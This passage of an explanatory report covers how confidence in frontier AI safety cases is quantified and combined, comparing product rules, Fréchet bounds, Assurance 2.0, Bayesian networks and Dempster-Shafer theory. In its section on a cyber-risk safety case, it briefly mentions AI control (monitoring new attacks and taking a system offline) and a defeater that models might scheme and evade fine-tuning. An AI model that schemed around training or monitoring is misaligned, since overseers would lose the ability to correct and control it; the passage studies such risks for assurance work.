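Anterola and colleagues therefore looked for what the developers' existing thresholds had in common. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to double the normal rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to 12 months of extra progress. Three months at five times the normal rate gives 15 months of progress instead of 3, and a year at double the rate gives 24 months instead of 12.

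The proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's own version of this index rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Claude Mythos Preview 134 days later. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

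The equivalence does not hold over longer periods. A developer that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress. That is three times as much as either original threshold requires, but it would still not cross the proposed one. The measure also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the developer bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress would justify more caution whatever caused it, because it would increase the other risks too.

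## How is confidence in separate claims combined into confidence in the whole?

An assessor can judge how likely each claim about a system is to be true, even when nobody could put a figure on the harm involved, as with automated AI research. This probability is the assessor's confidence in the claim. Doubt is one minus confidence, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. Because every claim is either true or false, confidence has the same unit whether the evidence is a test score, a proof or an opinion.

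The developer of the example system can convert all five results. Suppose that measurement errors follow a normal distribution and that each stated uncertainty is one standard deviation:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The true biology score is at most 70% | 79% |
| The true cyber result is at most 16 steps | 97.7% |
| The true rate of serious medical errors is at most 5% | 99.9% |
| The filter really stops at least 90% of harmful requests | 97.7% |
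| The risk really is no worse than "low" | 85% |

The first four figures follow from the ratios of margin to uncertainty. The 85% is the assessor's own estimate, perhaps based on how often the panel has been right before. A calculation of confidence can include the panel's rating, although a safety margin could not.

The conversion loses information. Models that scored 20% and 40% on the biology test would both get a confidence above 99%, although the first is much further from the limit. A confidence of 50% could mean that two good tests disagree, or that nobody has run a test. For this reason, the method in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty separate.

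Confidence also leaves out how much harm would follow if the claim were false. The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe one way to bring it back in, which they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if the argument is wrong

Suppose a system would do $1 million of harm a year if its safety argument is right and $1 billion if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected harm is about $51 million a year, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. With 99% confidence, the expected harm falls to about $11 million.

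### What the confidence is about

Each figure in the table concerns a narrow claim about a test. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a measured claim, which describes the evidence, from a useful claim, which the safety case needs. In its example, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes during the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, but these figures didn't show where armour was needed because they covered only planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

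The biology result similarly supports the claim that the model's true score is at most 70%, but the useful claim is that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. If the assessor is 79% confident in the first claim, and 80% confident that a model within that limit would be no help, this argument supports only about 63% confidence (0.79 × 0.80) in the useful claim.

High confidence doesn't show that the evidence was any good, either. An assessor who was 90% confident before a test and is still 90% confident after it has learned nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare the two figures, for example with a measure that they credit to Keynes:

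weight of evidence = log(confidence after / confidence before)

With base-10 logarithms, a rise from 50% to 90% gives a weight of 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". No change gives a weight of 0.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose that a system is safe only if 20 claims are all true, and that the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, learning that one is true does not change the assessor's confidence in the others. The confidence that all 20 are true is then the product:

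0.95 × 0.95 × ... × 0.95 = 0.95^20 = 0.36

So the assessor should be only 36% confident in the whole, even though no single claim looks weak.

Claims in a real safety case often depend on one another. A stricter filter makes it more likely that the system blocks enough harmful requests, but less likely that it answers enough urgent medical questions. In the worst case, no two of the 20 claims can be false together, so the chance that some claim is false is the sum of the doubts, 20 × 5% = 100%. Having 95% confidence in each claim therefore doesn't guarantee any confidence that all 20 are true.

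Dependence can also help. If one competent team did all the work, the claims may tend to be true or false together. At the extreme, all 20 are true or all 20 are false, and confidence in the whole is 95%. These two extremes are called the Fréchet bounds. For n claims with confidences c1 to cn:

- lowest possible confidence that all are true = c1 + c2 + ... + cn − (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative
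- highest possible confidence that all are true = the smallest of c1 to cn

The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the doubts. For the example system's five claims, the bounds are 59% and 79%, and the product is 64%. The bounds are fairly close because most of the doubts are small. For the 20 claims, the bounds are 0% and 95%, so an assessor who doesn't know how the claims depend on each other can conclude almost nothing about the whole.

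Under either rule, the assessor would need about 99.75% confidence in each of the 20 claims to have 95% confidence in the whole. Adding another uncertain claim lowers the result. A developer who states an assumption will therefore get a lower figure than a competitor who leaves it unstated, even though both systems depend on it.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby used both rules in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and judging safety cases. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), limits a case to five kinds of building block. A decomposition block, for example, splits a claim into subclaims, and a substitution block replaces a claim with another that supports it.

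A block can also have a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims establish the claim above them, the parent claim. If an author argues that a system is safe because it handles hazards A, B and C, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards to consider. Bloomfield and Rushby want the parent claim to follow with certainty from the subclaims and the side-claim. They argue that if the subclaims only suggest that the parent claim is true, the gap may hide a safety flaw.

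Assessors first check whether the reasoning is valid and the evidence good enough for them to accept each claim as true. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning might be wrong. The author must answer each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small doubts can add up, so ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not. The assessors finish these checks when they believe no credible new information would change the decision, and they calculate a probability only afterwards.

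Assurance 2.0 does not seem to be widely used. When Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. Only one of the 19 had a positive view of quantitative methods in general.

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending two rules for general use, multiplying the confidences in subclaims and adding up the doubts. Both rules gave very low confidence in the top claim, and the result hardly depended on the argument's structure. Low confidence can be correct. If 20 independent claims must all be true and each is held with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole should be about 36%. Their better reason is that an author may put several subclaims under one parent for different purposes. Two subclaims might cover different hazards, or they might be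 separate reasons to believe the same thing, in which case the second should raise confidence.

### A different rule for each kind of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby now ask assessors to imagine all the ways the parent claim could be false, which they call concerns, and to give each a probability. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns. The assessor bases confidence in the parent on how much the subclaims eliminate together, then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim.

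**Diverse evidence.** Suppose a developer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault might switch on. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods would fail independently, the claim remains in doubt only where both have missed something, so the assessor multiplies the doubts:

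doubt in the parent = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

Confidence in the parent claim is therefore 99.5%. But the assessor may be only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying by 90% reduces the result to 89.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the static analysis has reduced confidence. The calculation gives no credit if the methods turn out not to be independent, although the assessor would still have the test results. If the assessor uses the 95% from testing in that case, the total is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

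Multiplying the doubts also ignores how confident the assessor was at the start. Suppose they were already 90% confident because they trusted the programmers, and the static analysis left them at 90%. The analysis added no information, but the formula still cuts the doubt from 5% to 0.5%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, would leave them at 95%. If they had started at 50%, it would give 99.4%, close to the formula's 99.5%. Both Bayesian calculations assume that the two results are independent given whether the claim is true. Checking the weight of evidence first should reveal when the static analysis adds nothing, because its weight would be 0.

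**Partitioned hazards.** Here each subclaim covers a separate part of the concerns. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system handles them. Confidence in the parent is the weighted average:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

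With 99% confidence in the side-claim that the three parts don't overlap and leave nothing out, the result is 89.6%.

**Containment.** Sometimes one subclaim eliminates only concerns that another has already eliminated, as when a developer repeats some of the tests from a larger set. The smaller set adds nothing, so confidence in the parent is the higher of the two confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the rule gives a cautious estimate when an assessor can't show that two pieces of evidence are independent. With 49% confidence in each of two subclaims, confidence in the parent is 49% if they overlap completely, 74% if they are independent and 98% if they don't overlap at all.

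**Cumulative claims.** In some arguments each subclaim depends on the success of the one before, as when a monitoring team must notice an attack before anyone can respond to it. The assessor multiplies the confidences, but each is the confidence in a step given that the earlier steps have worked:

confidence in the parent = c(A) × c(B, given A) × c(C, given A and B)

This is the old product rule with the dependence included, and Bloomfield and Rushby still consider it the right one for such arguments.

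They applied all the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | Assumption | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | all must be true, dependence unknown | 55% |
| Product | all must be true, independent | 61.2% |
| Cumulative | B is 89% likely given A, C is 95% likely given both | 76.1% |
| Simple average | separate parts with equal weights | 85% |
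| Weighted average | separate parts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Containment | the best subclaim covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Diversity | independent reasons to believe the same claim | 99.7% |

Depending on the rule, the doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, so choosing the wrong rule can cause a far larger error than misjudging one of the confidences by a few points. If nobody knows how the subclaims are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions to see how much the answer changes. For more complicated dependence, they recommend a Bayesian network, which models how each quantity affects the others. They reject Dempster-Shafer theory, another way of combining evidence.

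### When one hazard has no support

The weighted average can give high confidence to a system with an obvious gap. Suppose the assessor has no confidence at all that the system handles the third part of the risk, which carries a weight of 10%. The rule gives:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 82.5%

The product of the same three confidences is 0. If the weights are the chances that each kind of emergency comes next, the average is the probability that the system will cope with the next emergency. The product is the probability that it can cope with all three kinds, assuming independence. A safety case usually requires the product, because the system will face more than one emergency. Over 20 emergencies, the system has an 88% chance of meeting the third kind at least once.

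Bloomfield and Rushby answer similar counterexamples from two NASA researchers by arguing that assessors check logical soundness before they calculate anything. Nobody would accept a subclaim as true if they had 0% confidence in it, so the parent claim would have no support. The assessment would stop until the developer had fixed the case, so no decision maker would see the 82.5%.

This reply works for a confidence of 0%, but the logical check gives only a yes or no, and no fixed level of confidence is required for a yes. Suppose the assessors accept the third subclaim with only 60% confidence. The weighted average is then 88.5%, just two points below the original 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby hope people will look at the separate confidences, where the 60% is easy to notice, but someone who sees only the total will miss it. They also suggest keeping the product and the sum of doubts as warning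 signals, since the confidence each method gives falls sharply when one subclaim is weak. With 60% in place of 80%, the product drops from 68% to 51%.

In the 2026 revision of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the calculation only as an additional tool. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on software for checking such cases, likewise states that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

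### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

Ten months before the new method appeared, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the older rules to an inability argument, which aims to show that an AI system cannot cause a particular harm. Developers can also argue that their safeguards would stop a capable system from causing the harm (a control argument), or that the system can be trusted not to cause it (a trustworthiness argument). Inability arguments suit weaker models. A developer could hardly make one about cyber attacks for Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in the simulated attack on a company network.

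The researchers started from a template that Goemans and colleagues had published in 2024. Its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One branch covers known types of attack, for which the developer can test the model. The other covers new types, which nobody can test for in advance, so the developer relies on spotting them after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded part of this second branch into a claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

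- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the AI offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

A side-claim was that these steps follow one another without delay. The researchers also recorded two defeaters: new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep a product running might ignore the shutdown procedure.

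### Asking a panel of language models

To get probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their 50 experts were copies of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, with roles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 points. The final figure was an average weighted toward experts whose answers had changed less between rounds.

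The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. They then used it to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters in the original template was to hold. Seven were rated between 62% and 73% likely, including "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" at 71%. The eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, was rated 19% likely.

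Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and found that each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 points. They value this consistency because it lets outsiders reproduce the figures. But 50 copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge. The Metaculus questions also had clear outcomes, whereas nobody has recorded how often defeaters like these hold. If the panel's figures were correct and the defeaters independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. The researchers expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

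### What the calculation gave

The panel's figures did not go into the calculation of overall confidence. For that, Barrett and colleagues assumed a set of values for illustration:

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Updating the safety case | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Taking the AI offline | 80% | 70% | 56% |

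They also assumed 80% confidence that there would be no delay between the steps. The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 17%. The seven separate doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of 0.

The results are low partly because the inputs are low, but raising the inputs would not help much unless they became very high. To be 95% confident in this small part of the argument, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements under either rule. The complete safety case is much larger, and Barrett and colleagues point out that even 95% may be too little when the possible harm is severe. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as the claim that managers would shut down a profitable product.

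They also doubted that the subclaims were independent, since the same budget and staff might support all three. Dependence could raise the true figure above the product, but not above 48%, because the whole response cannot be more likely to succeed than detection alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example with their new method and classed it as cumulative, because each step depends on the one before. They multiplied 48%, 81% and 56% to get 21.8%, but left out the side-claim about delays. Including it, as their method requires, gives 17% again. They call the product exact for this case, but only the arithmetic is exact, since the inputs are assumed. The new rules raise the result only when an argument contains diverse evidence or separate hazards, and this one contains neither.

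The calculation was more useful for deciding what to work on. If the developer could answer the defeater about undetected attacks, and confidence in the detection evidence rose from 60% to 85%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. Answering the defeater about managers, and so raising that evidence from 80% to 90%, would bring it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues turned such comparisons into a priority score:

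priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence from answering it) / effort

Using assumed values, the researchers scored the detection problem at (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the management problem at (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The gain in confidence (0.08 and 0.03) hardly affects either score, because it is about a tenth the size of the probability or less. The formula has weights to correct this, but the researchers set them to 1 in the example. They advise developers to test how much other weights would change the order of the problems.

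### What Barrett and colleagues concluded

Barrett and colleagues concluded that overall confidence in a complete version of the case could easily fall to zero under these rules. They agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are best for comparing arguments and exploring the effects of changing an input, and that nobody should trust them as absolute values. They still recommended the wider method, because searching systematically for doubts improves a safety case even when the final number is of little use. They wanted people from outside the company to join that search. They thought a realistic aim might be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer had tried to reduce them.

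They also proposed putting a probability in the claim itself. The claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" states no probability, so all the uncertainty is left outside the argument, in the assessor's confidence. A developer could instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is no more than a stated percentage. An assessor who is only 60% confident that a system will never cause a billion dollars of damage might be 95% confident that the yearly chance of such damage is below 1%. The developer would need a risk model to support the 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put the probability in the claim when a decision depends on that probability.

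## Can the calculated confidence be trusted?

Researchers have proposed various ways to calculate confidence since the 1990s. The main alternatives to Bloomfield and Rushby's rules are Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and the minimum/maximum rule.

The same small example works for all three. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) considers two pieces of evidence that a complicated algorithm is correct. The first is a set of test results, which the assessor is 90% sure are accurate. No finite set of tests could cover everything the algorithm might do, so even accurate results would give the claim only 17% support. The second is a formal proof, which would give the claim 100% support if it were right, but no expert has checked it yet and the assessor is only 50% sure of it. Multiplying each pair of figures gives 15.3% for the tests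 and 50% for the proof.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities, with arrows showing which ones affect which. Each quantity has a table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of the quantities that point to it. A claim with ten true-or-false subclaims would need 1,024 entries, so assessors often use a formula instead. When either piece of evidence could establish the claim by itself, the usual formula is the noisy-OR:

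confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − 0.153) × (1 − 0.5)

The leakage k is the assessor's confidence in the claim for reasons other than the listed evidence. If k is 0, the result is 57.7%.

The assessor can also use the formula to see where more work would raise the total most. Complete certainty about the test results would raise it only to 58.5%. If an expert checked the proof and confidence in it rose to 90%, the total would be 91.5%.

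The matching formula for claims that must all be true is the noisy-AND. At full link strength, it is the product rule with a further deduction, called leakage, for anything the argument has overlooked. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers have found every hazard, is 80% sure that they have dealt with them, and deducts 10% for leakage. The result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 64.8%.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

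Dempster-Shafer theory separates ignorance from disbelief. It divides an assessor's opinion into belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the algorithm example, neither the tests nor the proof counts against the claim, so the tests give 0.153 belief and 0.847 uncertainty, and the proof gives 0.5 of each.

Combining the two gives 57.7% belief, the same as the noisy-OR. The remaining 42.3% is the probability that the algorithm is wrong in the Bayesian network, but ignorance in Dempster-Shafer theory. An assessor who doesn't know whether the claim is true needs more evidence, while one who disbelieves it should look for the fault.

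The calculation is longer when some evidence counts against the claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examine a case in which two analyses support the claim that a hazard occurs less than once in a million. The first gives 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, and the second gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rule multiplies every pairing, throws away the pairings that contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

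- contradictions = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19, which leaves 0.81
- belief = (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.81 = 0.815
- disbelief = (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.81 = 0.111
- uncertainty = (0.2 × 0.3) / 0.81 = 0.074

Throwing away the contradictions can mislead. Suppose operating records now show the hazard occurring far too often, and the assessor rates them 0.05 for belief, 0.9 for disbelief and 0.05 for uncertainty. The combined figures become 0.326, 0.660 and 0.014. The evidence conflicts badly, yet the stated uncertainty is lower than before. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

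### The minimum/maximum rule

This rule takes the lowest confidence when all the claims must be true, and the highest when any one of them is enough. For the tests and the proof, the maximum is 50%. If two claims with 90% and 80% confidence both had to be true, the minimum would be 80%, compared with 72% under the product rule.

Taking the minimum only requires that confidence levels can be ranked, so it also works with words. If confidence in one claim is "high" and in another "moderate", the minimum is "moderate". Confidence also doesn't fall just because an argument gets longer, which is one reason some researchers have turned to possibility theory, which uses this rule.

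But a minimum is the upper Fréchet bound on the probability that all the claims are true. It equals that probability only in the most favourable case, though it is easy to misread as the probability itself.

### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence, from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a closely related method, and one used a weighted average.

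For each proposal, they first tried to reproduce the example published with it, then looked for a variation whose result no sensible engineer would accept. Where possible, they kept the original rules and weights to avoid being accused of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 proposals. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example they could not plausibly vary.

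One counterexample concerns a method that averages Dempster-Shafer figures over all the hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, engineers had a formal proof that they had eliminated the hazard, and the assessor's belief was 0.8. For the last hazard it was 0.815, so the average was 0.801. Then they supposed that somebody had typed the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20. That proof was now worthless, and belief fell to 0.05:

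(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The overall figure fell by less than four points, even though one hazard now had almost no support. The method's test for an argument was whether its belief was high compared with its uncertainty. The uncertainty here was only 0.096, so the argument would still pass.

The other concerns a Bayesian network for a very short argument that the system is safe because the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input is the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

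| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An assessor who was practically certain that the list had gaps would therefore still be 86% confident in the system.

Another Bayesian network estimated the frequency and severity of failures separately. Graydon and Holloway tested it on two systems whose failures had the same four frequencies and the same four severities, paired differently. In one system the most severe failure was among the rarest, and in the other it was the most common. The total risks differed by a factor of about a million, but the network rated the two systems as equally safe.

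A questionnaire about hazard records had a simpler flaw. One question was whether there was information on the staff's competence, so the answer would be yes even if that information showed the staff were incompetent.

Some of the counterexamples are less damaging than others. In one, the assessor was certain that the engineers had dealt with 4 of 20 hazards, had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about 3, but the method returned very low confidence in the system. Graydon and Holloway call this result implausible, but if "very high" means 95% and "high" means 85%, and the 20 claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 32%.

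They also merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system, and reported that belief fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They seem to have divided the sum for the three remaining hazards by 21. Dividing by 3 gives 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the way of counting hazards has changed.

### Illustrations in place of validation

Most proponents had not tested their methods. They presented an example in which the calculation gave a believable answer, or pointed out that the mathematics was sound. Graydon and Holloway did not dispute the mathematics, but sound mathematics doesn't make the inputs accurate or the structure right. They knew of only two empirical checks of these methods.

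In the first, 31 master's students judged how strongly various premises supported a conclusion. The researchers compared these judgements with the results of their formulas. The typical difference was between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on a verbal scale, about as large as the difference when the same student judged the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the formulas. The students could also have misjudged the arguments, and the formulas would then reproduce their mistakes.

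The second check was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about a method. None had data on whether the method made assessments more accurate, but thirteen agreed that it would, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

Neither check compared calculated confidence with later failures. Graydon and Holloway suggested making this comparison with historical records, and argued that if accidents were no rarer where confidence was high, the method could not be measuring confidence. Repeatability would not be enough to show that it was, since a method that always produced "medium" would also be repeatable.

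Such a comparison would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. It would also require many completed cases. If a method gave 95% confidence to each of 100 claims, about 5 should turn out false, or about 10 if the right figure were 90%. Chance shifts such counts by two or three, so even 100 completed cases would barely distinguish a good method from one that reported only half the true doubt. Many false claims would also go unnoticed, because an unsafe system can run for years without an accident.

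### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that these results are a cause for concern. They blame methods that use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In their own method, assessors check soundness first, so they would stop at the faulty proof for hazard 20 and never reach the calculation.

Their formula gives a second answer for the incomplete list of hazards, with far more sensible figures than the network's. It multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, the result is 89.9% if completeness is 99.9% certain, 76.5% if it is 85% certain, and 0.09% if it is 0.1% certain.

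For the 21 hazards, however, their formula is no better than the one it replaces. With equal weights it would give the same 0.765, and they concede that it is not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. The only protection against a weak subclaim is the judgment of the people who decide which claims to accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss the objection that the average depends on how hazards are counted. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the first is split into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this example contrived because each new subclaim would have only a tenth of the tests, which would support less confidence than all of them. That isn't always so, since each of ten hazards could have its own complete proof. Using their weights is a better answer to the objection. If the first subclaim carries half the risk,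 each of its ten parts carries a twentieth, and the weighted average stays at 72.5%.

This shows that the method avoids certain known mistakes, provided that assessors reliably reject weak claims, but it does not validate the method. Someone would have to test whether assessors do reject them reliably. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves only hope that the method "will prove valuable".

### What practitioners do

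Most people who write safety cases don't calculate confidence. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19 of them. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in such work, most often in the car industry, defence, aviation or rail. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently and then discussed their differences.

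All 19 had relied on review by colleagues. Twelve had searched for defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

Thirteen practitioners had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, but neither of the two who had used them was in this group. One of the two was positive and the other gave no clear answer. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the methods' reputation than of their performance. Still, the practitioners had specific reasons for doubt. They didn't know whether the methods worked, where the inputs should come from, or whether a result such as 82% was enough to approve a system. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident and then having to prove it. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because other people might believe it.

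They were much more positive about looking for defeaters. One participant's company had written a safety case for every release of its product. Its first search for defeaters found about 25 problems it had missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and nobody knows what another thorough review would have found. But the company did find real problems, a result that neither of the two empirical checks in the NASA study produced.

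### How much work the calculations take

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work three methods would require: a Bayesian method, a Dempster-Shafer method, and Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus. In Certus, assessors describe their belief in words and choose a rule for each step, such as taking the minimum.

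They based the size of their model safety case on six published ones. It has 226 claims and about 130 pieces of evidence. They assumed that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes, that a decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds, and that software can fill in most of the settings for four steps out of five. Splitting their totals into the two kinds of work gives:

| Method | Combining claims | Judging evidence | Total |
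|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 2 hours | 11 hours | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 3 hours | 11 hours | 14 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer | 4 hours | 22 hours | 26 hours |

The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because it requires two judgements for each piece of evidence, and the model allows five minutes for both. If the second judgement took no extra time, the total would be about 15 hours. Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition and call the totals rough illustrations. Diemert works for a company that develops software for managing safety cases.

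Even if the true figures were several times higher, the work would take a week or two instead of two or three days, which is modest for a system that could kill people. Other methods may take much more time. The Bayesian network with the list of hazards requires nine probabilities and a table for every step, so an assessor would have to supply about 2,000 probabilities for a case of this size. The model also leaves out the time several assessors would need to settle disagreements.

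### One fault in many branches

An argument tree shows how each piece of evidence supports the claims above it, but not what the pieces of evidence have in common. Hobbs and colleagues took up this problem after someone discovered, when a safety case had already been issued, that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration. The discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, in many branches of the tree.

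Their solution is to attach information to each piece of evidence, such as who produced it, who approved it, when, and with what equipment. A program then looks for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it lowers confidence in all evidence that involves the same person or device and recalculates the total.

This was tried on a train control system's safety case, which had 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program detected that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%, so confidence of 80%, for example, would fall to about 26%.

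The exact percentage means little, since Hobbs and colleagues treat the confidence levels in a safety case as starting points to adjust, not as accurate values. They use such ratios only to find weak points, which requires much less accuracy than deciding whether a system is safe. A manager who saw this result could have a second person check Green's work before the system entered service, although a quick approval doesn't prove that a review was careless. The program can find only the connections that somebody has recorded, and the list of possible connections has no clear limit, since it could include every supplier of every component.

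A Bayesian network can include a shared factor directly. Suppose the same team ran the example system's biology test and cyber exercise, and an assessor is 90% sure that the team brought out the model's full ability. If it did, the assessor is 95% confident in each of the two claims, and if it didn't, only 40%. Confidence in each claim alone is then 89.5%, and confidence in both is:

0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.4² = 82.8%

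Multiplying 89.5% by itself would give 80.1%, which is close. But if the assessor learns that the team did poor work, confidence that both claims are true falls to 16%. Someone who treated the claims as independent, and corrected only the biology result, would still be 36% confident in both.

A network includes the shared factor only if somebody thinks of it, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no program can derive the network from the argument alone. Mistakes in a network can also be hard to see. In their December 2025 paper, they describe a network in which a faulty system passes its tests 5% of the time if the means of checking the results is sound, and 30% of the time if it isn't. The overall pass rate for a faulty system must lie between those two figures, but the paper gives it as 33.07%.

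## How can a combined figure hide the true level of assurance?

Assurance is justified confidence that the safety claim is true. A combined figure can overstate it because some of the inputs are wrong or because the method of combining them loses something important. An assessor can check which by asking whether the figure would still mislead if every input were correct. If it would, the problem is in the method and better measurements won't fix it; otherwise, the problem is in the inputs.

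### A failed test behind a good average

Suppose the developer of the example system retrains the model, and its biology score rises from 62% to 77%. That is 7 points over the limit, so the fractional margin for biology is now −7/70, or −10%. The other margins stay the same:

mean = (−10% + 25% + 60% + 4.4%) / 4 = 19.9%

The mean was 25.2% before, so someone who saw only the two means would think the system was still comfortably within its limits. Dividing the margins by the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the mean of the four ratios is still about 1.6 even though the ratio for biology is −0.7.

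No biology score could make the mean fractional margin negative. If the model answered every biology question correctly, the biology margin would be −43% and the mean would still be 11.6%. Adding easy tests would hide the biology result further. With six more tests, each with a margin of 60%, the mean for the model that scored 77% would rise to 43.9%.

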